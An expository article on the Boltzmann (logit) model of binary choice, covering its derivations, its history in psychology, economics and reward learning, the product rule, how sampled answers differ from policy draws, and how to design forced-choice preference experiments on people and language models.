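# The Boltzmann model of binary choice: inferring an agent's preferences from two-option answers, and how this differs from sampling actions from a policy

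## The model: utilities, temperature and a random answer

The Boltzmann model of binary choice is a formula for how often an agent, such as a shopper or a language model, picks each of two options. It suits agents that pick the option they value more often than not, but not every time. The closer the two options are in value, the more often the agent picks the worse one. Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, to infer from an agent's answers which option it values more and by how much.

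The model is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, who studied how the velocities in a gas are distributed at a given temperature. In his distribution, a state becomes exponentially rarer as its energy rises relative to the temperature. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) applies this to choice by treating utility as energy with the sign reversed, and temperature as proportional to the typical size of the agent's mistakes. Economists call the formula the logit model, computer scientists call it softmax, and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, it is usually called Boltzmann rationality, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in that field.

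### From two utilities to a probability

An option is one of the things the agent chooses between, and its utility is a number for how much the agent values it. Label the options A and B. The utility gap, d, is the utility of A minus the utility of B, so d is positive when A is the better option. The temperature, T, is a positive number on the same scale as the utilities, and it sets how noisy the choice is. The model is then

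P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where P(A) is the probability that the agent picks A, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The agent picks B the rest of the time.

Suppose A has utility 3, B has utility 2 and the temperature T is 1. The utility difference d is then 1, and P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368 ≈ 0.731, so the agent chooses the better option about 73% of the time. This is the running example from here on.

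Many writers prefer the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, which alignment researchers also call the rationality parameter, since a larger β means fewer mistakes. The exponent is then −βd. Either way d and T enter the formula only through their ratio, which is why answers alone can reveal d/T and never the two numbers separately. The ratio also has a direct meaning. Divide P(A) by P(B) to get the odds on A, and the result is exp(d/T). Take the natural logarithm, and the log-odds are

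ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = d/T

In the running example, the odds are 2.718 to 1 and the log-odds are 1. Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the agent favours B. Unlike probabilities, they increase linearly with the gap. Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 doubles the log-odds but raises P(A) only from 0.731 to 0.881.

The formula is the two-option case of a more general one. The softmax formula gives each option on a menu a weight, exp(utility/T), and sets its probability to its share of the total weight. With A and B alone on the menu,

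P(A) = exp(u_A/T) / ( exp(u_A/T) + exp(u_B/T) )

where u_A and u_B are the two utilities. Divide the top and the bottom by exp(u_A/T). The top becomes 1, the bottom becomes 1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/T), and the binary formula is back. The division also shows that only the difference between the utilities matters. Utilities of 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 103 and 102, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

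With the gap held at 1, temperature alone moves the agent from hesitant to nearly infallible:

| Temperature T | Inverse temperature β | Log-odds d/T | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |

As T approaches zero, the magnitude of d/T grows without bound, and P(A) approaches 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better, however small the gap. If the options are exactly tied, P(A) is one half at every temperature. As T goes to infinity, d/T approaches zero and every choice approaches a fair coin toss. For large T, P(A) is close to 1/2 + d/(4T), so at T = 100 the running example's gap of 1 moves P(A) about a quarter of a percentage point from one half.

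Both temperature extremes limit what can be learned about an agent's preferences. At the hot end, its answers are coin tosses and carry no information. At the cold end, it never errs, so its answers reveal which option it ranks higher but not by how much, because a utility gap of 0.01 and a gap of 100 produce identical answers. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* about a fully informed chooser, whose behaviour shows the order of its preferences but hides their intensity. Strength of preference can be measured only because the agent makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the gap is wide.

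At any positive temperature, the model gives the better option more than half of the probability, so it cannot describe an agent that reliably picks what it values less. But people do sometimes err in a consistent direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities, and they argue that adding noise to rational choice cannot account for such patterns. A high temperature is therefore the wrong description of a bias, because it only moves the better option's probability towards one half, whereas a bias can push it below one half.

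The following sections use "sampled Boltzmann experiment" to mean a two-option question whose answer is drawn at random, with the probability given by the Boltzmann model. This isn't a standard technical term. In the running example, we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and record "A" if it is below 0.731. A single answer can therefore be the option with lower utility even when the model is correct.

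### Derivation from noisy utilities

One reason to use this curve, rather than another that rises from 0 to 1, is that it can be derived by adding noise to the utilities. Each option's utility gets an independent random error, ε_A for A and ε_B for B, and the agent chooses the option with the larger sum. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, used to model extremes such as the highest flood of a year. With scale T, the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/T)).

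The agent picks A when u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B, or equivalently when ε_B < ε_A + d.

1. Hold ε_A fixed at some value x. The probability that ε_B falls below x + d is exp(−exp(−(x + d)/T)). Write z for exp(−x/T) and k for exp(−d/T), and this becomes exp(−kz).
2. Average over all the values that ε_A can take. The density of ε_A at x is (1/T) · z · exp(−z), so P(A) is the integral over x of (1/T) · z · exp(−(1 + k)z).
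3. Change the variable from x to z. Since (1/T) · z · dx equals −dz, and z falls from infinity to zero as x rises, the integral turns into that of exp(−(1 + k)z) from zero to infinity. Its value is 1/(1 + k), which is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

The result is exact. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the corresponding formula for any finite number of options. Other error distributions give different curves, and binary answers alone do not establish that the curve is logistic.

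Temperature sets the size of the errors. Each error has a standard deviation of πT/√6, or about 1.28T, and the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81T. In the running example, the two options' utilities differ by 1, while the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.81. This noise is large enough that the agent chooses the worse option 27% of the time.

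Disciplines disagree about what the errors represent. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, psychologists took individual choice to be inherently random, while the economist Daniel McFadden took each person's choice to be fully determined and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot see. For example, two commuters with the same age and income may differ in how much they dislike buses. On McFadden's reading, 0.731 is the share of people who prefer A among those who look identical to the analyst. The 2021 paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describes a third source of randomness, in which one person tries to pick the best option but misjudges the options under time pressure.

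The two readings predict different answers when the same question is repeated. Suppose one commuter is asked a hundred times, and nothing about her or the options changes. On McFadden's reading, she gives the same answer every time. If the error is instead a new misjudgement each time, she picks A about 73 times. An experimenter who repeatedly asks a single agent the same question, and treats the spread of answers as a measure of its utility gap, is assuming the second reading.

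### Derivation from a price on precision

The other derivation needs no errors at all. Here the agent chooses how to randomise. It selects a probability p of taking A, and it maximises its expected utility plus T times the entropy of its choice:

p · u_A + (1 − p) · u_B + T · H(p), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy, H, measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, for a fair coin. To find the best p, differentiate with respect to p and set the result to zero:

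d − T · ln( p / (1 − p) ) = 0

So the log-odds equal d/T, and solving for p gives the Boltzmann formula. The second derivative, −T/(p(1 − p)), is always negative, so this is the only maximum. For example, if the utilities are 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, always taking A scores 1, tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, and taking A with probability 0.731 scores 1.313, the maximum.

*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) explains the randomness by the effort that precision takes. In its model, the agent starts from a prior, the habitual choice probabilities it has learned from experience, and incurs a penalty of 1/β per unit of information for departing from it. When the prior is an even split between the options, this penalty differs from the entropy term only by a constant, and the agent is a Boltzmann chooser. When the prior is uneven, the log-odds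 become d/T plus the log-odds of the prior. On this account, choices are random because time or attention runs out before the agent has worked out which option is better, and temperature measures how scarce those resources are.

This account can be tested because an experimenter can control how long people have to answer. Ortega and Stocker gave 30 people puzzles with eight possible answers, one of them correct, and allowed 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The fitted inverse temperature rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed, which is good support for treating temperature as a resource. But a version of the Boltzmann formula with a prior fit better than the plain one, with a mean error of 0.0347 bits against 0.0498. Some of that advantage was to be expected, because the richer model takes its prior from the same data it is fitted to. Still, the plain formula predicts that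 people in a hurry will choose more evenly among all the answers, but they drifted towards their favourites instead.

Entropy can also represent the modeller's ignorance. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) supposes that a modeller knows only how far a person's choices fall short, on average, of the best available reward. Among all the choice probabilities with that average shortfall, the modeller adopts the ones with the highest entropy, so as to assume nothing further. These are again the Boltzmann probabilities, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. (In the running example, the shortfall is 0.269, the chance of a mistake times the reward lost, which is 1.) The randomness in this derivation implies nothing about the person's effort or misjudgement.

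Jeon and colleagues then equate this with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. That seems too strong, because Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to each option. The derivation constrains only an average over many choices, so an agent can meet that average while making some terrible choices.

All these routes end at the same curve, so a good fit to the curve cannot show which of them an agent took.

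### From Thurstone to reward learning

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to infer a scale of value from noisy comparisons. He assumed that each thing a person judges produces a fluctuating impression, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. His fluctuations followed a normal distribution, so his formula was close to the Boltzmann one but not identical. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the exact binary form in 1952, in work on ranking items from paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength and set the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as exp(utility/T), their model is the same as the one above.

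Duncan Luce gave the model an axiomatic basis in 1959. His choice axiom requires that the probability of choosing an option from a menu equal the probability of choosing anything in a smaller group that contains it, times the probability of choosing the option from that group alone. For instance, the chance of choosing tea from tea, coffee and juice must equal the chance of choosing a hot drink from all three times the chance of choosing tea over coffee. Luce proved that if no option ever has zero probability, the axiom holds exactly when choices follow the softmax formula, with utilities fixed up to an added constant. The axiom is trivially true for a menu of two, so it constrains choices only through larger menus.

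McFadden brought the formula into economics in a 1974 paper on what he called conditional logit analysis. Logit models for several options already existed, but he derived one from utility maximisation across a population. This made it a forecasting tool, first used for urban travel demand. In ACCESS Magazine, he credited earlier work in psychology by Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce.

Computer scientists adopted the model for reward learning, which tries to infer from human behaviour the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that a robot or other AI system should maximise. In 2007 and 2008 researchers applied Boltzmann probabilities to demonstrations, in which a person shows the system what to do, and others later applied them to comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues then proposed that these methods, and several more that looked unrelated, were instances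 of one scheme, which they named reward-rational choice. To interpret a piece of human behaviour under this scheme, an analyst must specify the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding" that links each option to a trajectory, meaning a course of behaviour by the robot. The trajectory's reward then replaces utility in the softmax formula.

| Human behaviour | Options the person had | What the options stand for |
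|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Themselves |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Themselves |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Staying put from that moment, or carrying on as planned |

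Under this scheme, a person who presses the off switch is answering whether it is better for the robot to stop or continue, even though nobody asked. If stopping is better by 1 and β is 1, the person presses with probability 0.731. A robot that assumes this model should treat the press as evidence, but not proof, that its plan was bad, because the same person would sometimes press the switch on a good plan. Switching off and comparing are binary choices, whereas demonstrations and corrections are choices from very large sets of options that nobody lists. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the analyst guesses the set wrongly, the inferred reward may be wrong too.

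They also ran simulations in small grid worlds to compare how fast different kinds of feedback teach a system. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, which is the T → 0 limit of the model, so the result concerns how much information each kind of feedback can carry and is not evidence that real people err in the way the Boltzmann formula describes.

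Comparisons have since become the standard case. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists a dozen works on learning from human preferences, several of them on language models, that all apply the logistic curve to the difference between two total rewards. Knox and colleagues also use the logistic curve, generally with the temperature at 1 because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing it, but they dispute that total reward is the right quantity to put into the formula. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because only the second contains any damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues predicted human subjects' choices better when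 they kept the logistic curve but replaced the sum of rewards with a measure of how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions.

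## Drawing a Boltzmann answer and drawing an action from a policy

A policy gives a probability for each action an agent can take in each situation it may meet. Drawing an action from a policy and running a sampled Boltzmann experiment both end in a random draw, but the Boltzmann procedure starts from utilities.

To draw a Boltzmann answer, given the utilities u_A and u_B and a temperature T:

1. Compute the gap d = u_A − u_B.
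2. Compute p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).
3. Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Return "A" if the number is below p, and "B" otherwise.

To draw an action from a policy, given an observation, or the whole history of observations and actions so far:

1. Find the probability distribution that the policy assigns to that observation or history.
2. Draw one action from the distribution and return it.

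An action drawn from a policy can be of any kind, such as a word, a steering angle or a sum of money, and the drawing procedure does not use a utility. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from states to distributions over actions and introduces the agent's reward function separately.

Drawing an action from a policy is hard to tell apart from drawing a Boltzmann answer if the policy's only actions are to say "A" and to say "B". Its distribution for any one question is then just the probability of saying "A". The difference is much clearer when the action is a steering angle, which doesn't answer a two-option question.

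### A single question tests nothing

If a policy outputs "A" 55% of the time, the Boltzmann procedure does the same when d/T is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 has finite log-odds, and d/T can take any finite value, so the procedure can exactly match any such probability on a single question, whatever produced the answers.

The 55% comes from *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021), in which Alice visits the first of two bars 55% of the time. To treat her as a Boltzmann chooser, a modeller must give that bar a reward about 0.2 higher than the other. The modeller then usually calls the other 45% of her visits suboptimal. Tolpin and Dobkin object that the rewards were made up to match Alice's behaviour, and that she may simply like a loud bar on some nights and a quiet one on others. The objection is hard to answer for a single question,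 because either mistakes or a taste for variety could produce the 55%.

### The product rule

The model has content only across questions. Utility gaps add up: the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Divide everything by T, and the log-odds add up too. Writing L(A, B) for the log-odds of choosing A over B,

L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C)

This assumes that the temperature is the same in all three questions and that an option's utility doesn't depend on which option it is compared with. The name "product rule" comes from the fact that adding log-odds means multiplying odds.

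Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73/0.27 = 2.70 in both questions. The odds on A over C must then be 2.70 × 2.70 = 7.31, and the probability is 7.31/8.31, or 88%.

A general policy can hold a separate probability for each pair, so it can give any figure for the third question. For example, 73%, 73% and 40% is a valid policy. A less contrived example is ε-greedy, a standard rule in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. With two options and ε at 0.54, it picks the better one with probability 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, however wide the gap between them, so all three of its figures are 73%. This agent has utilities and favours the better option, but it isn't a Boltzmann chooser.

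He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, give the rule in a form that needs no logarithms:

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C)

If we ask each of the three questions once, the left side is the probability that the answers form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. A Boltzmann agent sometimes contradicts itself in this way, but the two directions are equally likely, at about 6.4% each in the example.

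Conversely, if the product rule holds for every three options and no probability is 0 or 1, then some set of utilities reproduces all the answer probabilities, a result that He and Natenzon credit to Duncan Luce. One such set gives one option a utility of zero and every other option a utility of T times its log-odds of being chosen over that one. The product rule ensures that these utilities also fit the choices between the other options.

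Ten options make 45 pairs. A policy can have 45 unrelated probabilities, one per pair, but a Boltzmann agent's probabilities all follow from nine independent utility gaps, measured in units of T. Given the probabilities for one option against each of the other nine, the model predicts the remaining 36.

An experimenter can easily choose questions that cannot test the Boltzmann model. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) find that, for any collection of questions, the model can fail only if some of the questions form a closed loop. A chain of questions (A or B, B or C, C or D) has no loop, so the model fits any answers. A "star", in which the experimenter compares every option with one fixed reference option, also has no loop. Stars are common in experimental economics and psychology, according to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, and good data from one will always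 yield utilities, even if the model is wrong. Adding a question between two options that are not the reference closes a loop, so the answers can then contradict the model.

The product rule also picks out the logistic curve. Suppose only that the odds are some increasing function f of the gap. The product rule then requires f(x) · f(y) = f(x + y) for all gaps x and y, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses this argument for policies with three or more actions. There the odds multiply automatically, because all the probabilities come from one distribution. Separate two-option questions don't share a distribution, so the product rule is an extra assumption about the agent, and it may be false. Pitis notes that with only two actions, any increasing function of the gap would do. In practice, the curves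 can be hard to tell apart. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Louis Thurstone's normal curve predicts that it picks A over C 89% of the time, while the logistic curve predicts 88%.

Departures in real data can be much larger than that. He and Natenzon collect several, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, adds one from an experiment on snacks. Each row of the table lists three options in order, so that each beats or ties the next. The required figures follow from the product rule.

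| Choosers and options | First over second | Second over third | First over third, required | First over third, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison inmates picking the larger rectangle | 85% | 50% | 85% | 67% |
| Students choosing between lotteries | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| Female túngara frogs choosing a mate by his call | 63% | 84% | 90% | 69% |
| People choosing between KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks | 84% | 58% | 88% | 61% |

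All four observed figures fall well short, though it would take statistical tests to tell how large a shortfall chance alone could produce. According to He and Natenzon, the figures fall short because some pairs are easier to compare than others. The inmates could see which of two similarly shaped rectangles was larger, but struggled when one was a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. He and Natenzon analyse a model, proposed by Henry Halff in 1976, that divides the utility gap by a measure of how different the two options are. In Boltzmann terms, each pair has its own temperature. The model keeps a weaker version of the constraint. If the first two figures are both 73%, the third can be anything from 73% upwards.

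### Fresh draws and persistent policies

The snack figures may have another cause, because they pool the answers of many people. Si shows that a population with no randomness in it could have produced them:

| Share of people | Fixed ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

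Of these people, 58 + 23 + 3 = 84% prefer KitKat to M&M's, 58% prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks, and 61% prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks. Each person is a Boltzmann chooser at a temperature near zero, but their pooled choices break the product rule. Pooled choices from noisy choosers can also break it. If half the agents have d/T = 2 for both A over B and B over C, and the other half always choose at random, the pooled figures are 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 74% for A over C, where the product rule gives 83%.

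Differences in taste can't explain every failure, though. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking, and the pooled answers favour A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. At most 10% of people rank B above A, and at most 10% rank C above B. At least 80% must then rank A above B above C, so A can't beat C only 60% of the time. Si proves that 60% is still impossible if individuals choose at random, as long as their choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility between the options. On the snack data and a set of judgements about images, however, Si finds that differences between people explain the pooled answers better than difficulty of comparison does.

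Repeating the question separates the two kinds of randomness. The Boltzmann procedure draws a new number every time it runs, so once the utilities and the temperature are known, earlier answers are no help in predicting the next one. A policy can depend on history, or an agent can settle on one answer and keep to it. Compare two groups of agents, each facing the same question ten times:

- In one group, every agent says "A" with probability 0.73, drawn afresh each time. The number of "A" answers per agent averages 7.3, with a variance of 10 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 2.0.
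- In the other, 73% of the agents always say "A" and the rest always say "B". The number is 10 or 0. It still averages 7.3, but the variance is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 19.7.

The overall share of "A" answers is 73% in both groups, but the counts per agent differ. Most agents in the group with fresh draws give between six and nine "A" answers, while no agent in the other group does. In cases between these two, the variance of the count is about 2.0 × (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between two answers from the same agent. An r of just 0.1 nearly doubles the variance.

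Persistence also reduces the number of independent answers. If a hundred agents answer ten times each and every answer is a fresh draw, the standard error on the 73% is 1.4 percentage points. It rises to 4.4 points if each agent just repeats its first answer, because only a hundred of the thousand answers are then independent. Ten identical answers from a single agent are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because an agent that draws afresh with a 73% chance of "A" says "A" ten times in a row about 4% of the time.

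Real people seem to fall between the extremes. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, cites extensive evidence that individuals often answer the same question differently when asked it again. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries in two sessions. The majority's choice changed in only four pairs, all with fairly close expected values, but individuals changed their answers much more often. A stable overall share is therefore weak evidence that any one person's answers are stable.

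Laidlaw and Dragan stress the opposite tendency, using the example of a commuter who has taken the same slow route to work four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the commuter's reward function still predicts the fast route for the fifth day, because it treats the four slow trips as independent errors. Most people would predict the slow route. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore assign probabilities to whole policies, so that early actions become evidence about later ones.

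An agent's choices can also be more evenly spread than independent draws would be. Tolpin and Dobkin describe Bob, who has scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and who would be less happy with eggs every day. If Bob wants variety, then eating eggs yesterday should make porridge more likely today, and the number of egg breakfasts should vary less between ten-day stretches than it would with independent draws. This gives some way to test their complaint about calling random choice a mistake, because a taste for variety can produce a pattern in repeated answers that independent errors do not.

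A language model's answers may be independent because of the set-up. If the model samples its words at random and keeps no memory between conversations, its answers to the same question in separate conversations are independent, whatever their probabilities. This independence is therefore not evidence for the Boltzmann model in particular. If one conversation contains all ten questions, the earlier answers become part of the history, and later answers may depend on them.

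### The option and the act of answering

The Boltzmann formula uses the utilities of the options themselves. A policy assigns probabilities to actions. Saying "A" is an action, and getting A is only one of its possible consequences.

Suppose the experimenter carries out the agent's choice with probability q. Otherwise something happens that does not depend on the answer, with utility u_0. The expected utilities of the two acts are

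saying "A": q · u_A + (1 − q) · u_0

saying "B": q · u_B + (1 − q) · u_0

and the difference is q · d. If the experimenter honours one choice in ten, a gap of 1 between the options becomes a gap of 0.1 between the acts. At T = 1 the probability of saying "A" falls from 73% to 52.5%. If the question is purely hypothetical, q is zero and the answer is a coin toss.

An analyst who reads the 52.5% as a Boltzmann answer about the options will infer a gap ten times too small, or a temperature ten times too high. Checking the product rule won't reveal the error, because all the gaps shrink by the same factor and their log-odds still add up. But an agent may not weigh its answers this way. Someone who reports which option she likes better will say "A" 73% of the time at any q. An experimenter can tell which kind of agent is answering by varying q and checking whether the share of "A" answers changes.

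For an agent that never errs, q shouldn't matter as long as it is above zero, since q · d has the same sign as d. Chen and Schonger (2016), in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, prove a general version of this for people who care only about consequences, and use it to detect people who also care about the decision itself. In their laboratory experiment, subjects decided how much to donate to charity and sealed the decision in an envelope. A public randomising device then determined whether the experimenters shredded the envelope unopened. By Chen and Schonger's measure, subjects behaved 50% more morally when the decision was hypothetical, and 33% more morally in an online version. One plausible explanation is that the expected cost of a donation falls as shredding becomes more likely, while deciding to donate gives the same sense of having done one's duty.

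A binary version shows how much this could distort an inference. Suppose keeping the money is worth 1 more than donating it, saying "donate" is itself worth 0.5, and T is 1. If the experimenter carries out the choice with probability q, the gap in favour of saying "keep" is q − 0.5. When the experimenter always carries out the choice, the person says "keep" 62% of the time. When q is 0.1, the person says "keep" 40% of the time, so "donate" becomes the more common answer.

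Chen and Schonger's proof assumes that nobody picks a plainly worse option, but a Boltzmann chooser sometimes does. Its answers move towards 50% as q falls, even if it cares only about consequences. In a two-option experiment, a shift towards 50% therefore proves little about duty, whereas a majority that switches sides needs an explanation other than noise. The subjects in the envelope experiment chose amounts, and some of their extra generosity could also be noise, since a person who normally gives little has more room to err upwards.

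The consequences of an action can also depend on other people. When Tolpin and Dobkin's Alice cares whether she meets Bob, the value of going to a bar includes the chance of finding him there. She rates the first bar 0.2 higher than the second, and Bob goes to the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. If meeting him is worth 3 to her, the gap between her two actions is 0.2 + (0.55 − 0.45) × 3 = 0.5, and she goes to the first bar 62% of the time. If meeting him is worth −3 to her, the gap is −0.1 and she goes there 47.5% of the time. An observer who saw only those visits would conclude that she slightly prefers the second bar.

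Agents may also answer so as to influence the person asking. Economists have met this problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay for a public good. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2013) contrast the view that respondents always tell the truth with the view that they do so only when it is in their interest. On the second view, nobody can interpret an answer without knowing what the respondent expected it to lead to. Carson and his co-authors tested their theory in a field experiment with votes on providing a public good, and the results matched its predictions. They conclude that the findings cast doubt on the relevance of a large experimental literature built on questions with no consequences.

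Suppose a new park is worth 1 to a resident and the fee for it would cost her 2. Building the park and charging her the fee is then 1 worse for her than doing nothing, so at T = 1 a Boltzmann answer about the options is "yes" 27% of the time. But suppose she believes that a "yes" makes the park 50 percentage points more likely and that nobody will ever collect the fee. Saying "yes" is then worth 0.5 more to her than saying "no", and she says it 62% of the time. Her answers now depend on her beliefs about the survey as well as on how much she values the park.

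Strategic answers can obey the product rule. Suppose an agent wants to look generous, and the approval it gets for naming an option doesn't depend on the alternative. That approval adds to the option's utility, so the log-odds still add up. The rule breaks only if the reward for an answer depends on the pair, as when the agent tries to guess which of the two answers the asker hopes to hear.

### When the two procedures coincide

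A two-action policy and a Boltzmann chooser give the same answers with the same probabilities under three conditions. First, the policy's probabilities obey the product rule and are never 0 or 1. Second, its draws are independent, given the question. Third, the difference in value between saying "A" and saying "B" equals the difference in value between A and B themselves. If the third condition fails, the answers may still fit the Boltzmann formula, but the utilities in it are those of the acts of answering rather than the options themselves.

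Some policies are designed to follow the Boltzmann formula. According to Pitis, the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning is a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes the action and continues from there. With two actions, this is the binary Boltzmann formula, with d equal to the difference in Q. But Q covers everything that follows from an answer, including its effect on whoever hears it. Even with such a policy, an experimenter who wants the utilities of the options has to make sure that the answer affects only which option comes about.

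Other policies may match by accident or by imitation. A lookup table that holds 73%, 73% and 88% answers with the same probabilities as an agent that works out three utilities and adds noise, so no number of samples from these three questions can distinguish them. If the answers are independent and obey the product rule, an experimenter can claim only that the agent chooses as if it had utilities, with gaps of certain sizes in units of T. These gaps are useful because they predict the answers to pairs nobody has asked about, though a lookup table could hold different values for those pairs.

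*Time will tell* states that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, so inferring even the sign of a gap requires such an assumption. Suppose an agent's momentary gap in favour of A is +1 on 73% of occasions and −5 on the remaining 27%. It picks A 73% of the time, but on average it values B more, by about 0.62. The Boltzmann model excludes such a case by assuming that the noise in the comparison is symmetric, so that an agent picks A more than half of the time only if it values A more on average. If an experimenter assumes symmetry and also records how long each answer takes, then according to *Time will tell*, the response times identify more than the answers alone can, including preferences between options that the agent has never had to choose between.

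## Designing the questions

An experimenter first has to decide what the options are. The Boltzmann model gives each option a single utility, so each description should be complete and should use the same words in every question. Otherwise the agent may fill in missing details differently from one question to the next. For example, "a week in Norway" may suggest summer when the alternative is a week in Spain, and winter when it is a week of skiing in Austria. The answers can then violate the product rule even though the agent's preferences are stable.

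*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, uses statements about the state of the world as options and asks the model which implied state it would prefer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) specifies its options more precisely, as investment portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation.

### Getting one of two answers

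Both studies use forced choice, a question format that allows only the two listed answers. Buchanan and Foster tell the model to reply with A or B only, and end the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token (the unit of text a model emits) should be a letter. For models whose internals they can inspect, they read the probability of each letter instead of sampling replies. Some models have several tokens for the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and the probabilities of those tokens must be added.

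Forced choice hides the difference between an agent that finds two options equally good and one that cannot compare them, since both may answer "A" half the time. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), which studies language models that judge other models' responses, accepts ties and counts each as half a win for each option.

Some replies will still choose neither option. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models Buchanan and Foster tested, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two letters. They report these replies separately and leave them out of the fit. Suppose an agent says "A" 50% of the time, "B" 25% of the time, and refuses otherwise. Dropping the refusals leaves odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of 0.69. If the experimenter splits the refusals evenly between A and B, the log-odds fall to 0.51, and the preference looks weaker than it is.

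Dropping refusals is safe only if the agent is as likely to refuse when it would have picked A as when it would have picked B. Suppose the agent in the running example, which picks A 73% of the time, refuses in half the cases where it would have picked A. Then 58% of the remaining answers are A, and the estimated log-odds are 0.31 instead of 1. We can't observe the missing answers, but a refusal rate that varies with the options is a warning, so it is worth reporting the rate for every question.

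### How many repeats

A question needs more repeats when its answers are more lopsided. If the probability of "A" is p, a small increase in the log-odds raises it by p(1 − p) times that increase, so the slope is p(1 − p). The variance of a single answer, scored 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", is also p(1 − p). The information an answer carries about the log-odds is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is therefore roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

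| True log-odds | P(A) | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | about 3,760 |

Estimating the log-odds of a pair to a given precision takes over five times as many answers when the log-odds are 3 as when the pair is tied, because the share of "A" answers changes less with the log-odds when one option is strongly preferred. Moving the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the share from 50% to 73%, but moving them from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

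Buchanan and Foster ask most of their sampled questions 20 to 50 times. Twenty answers leave a standard error of at least 0.45, which is too imprecise for a single pair, but they fit one utility formula to 400 pairs together. Repeating a question does not reduce errors caused by its wording. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses these errors by asking about each pair in several wordings and in both orders, with two randomly drawn letters as labels. It samples a set number of replies to each version and discards those it cannot parse.

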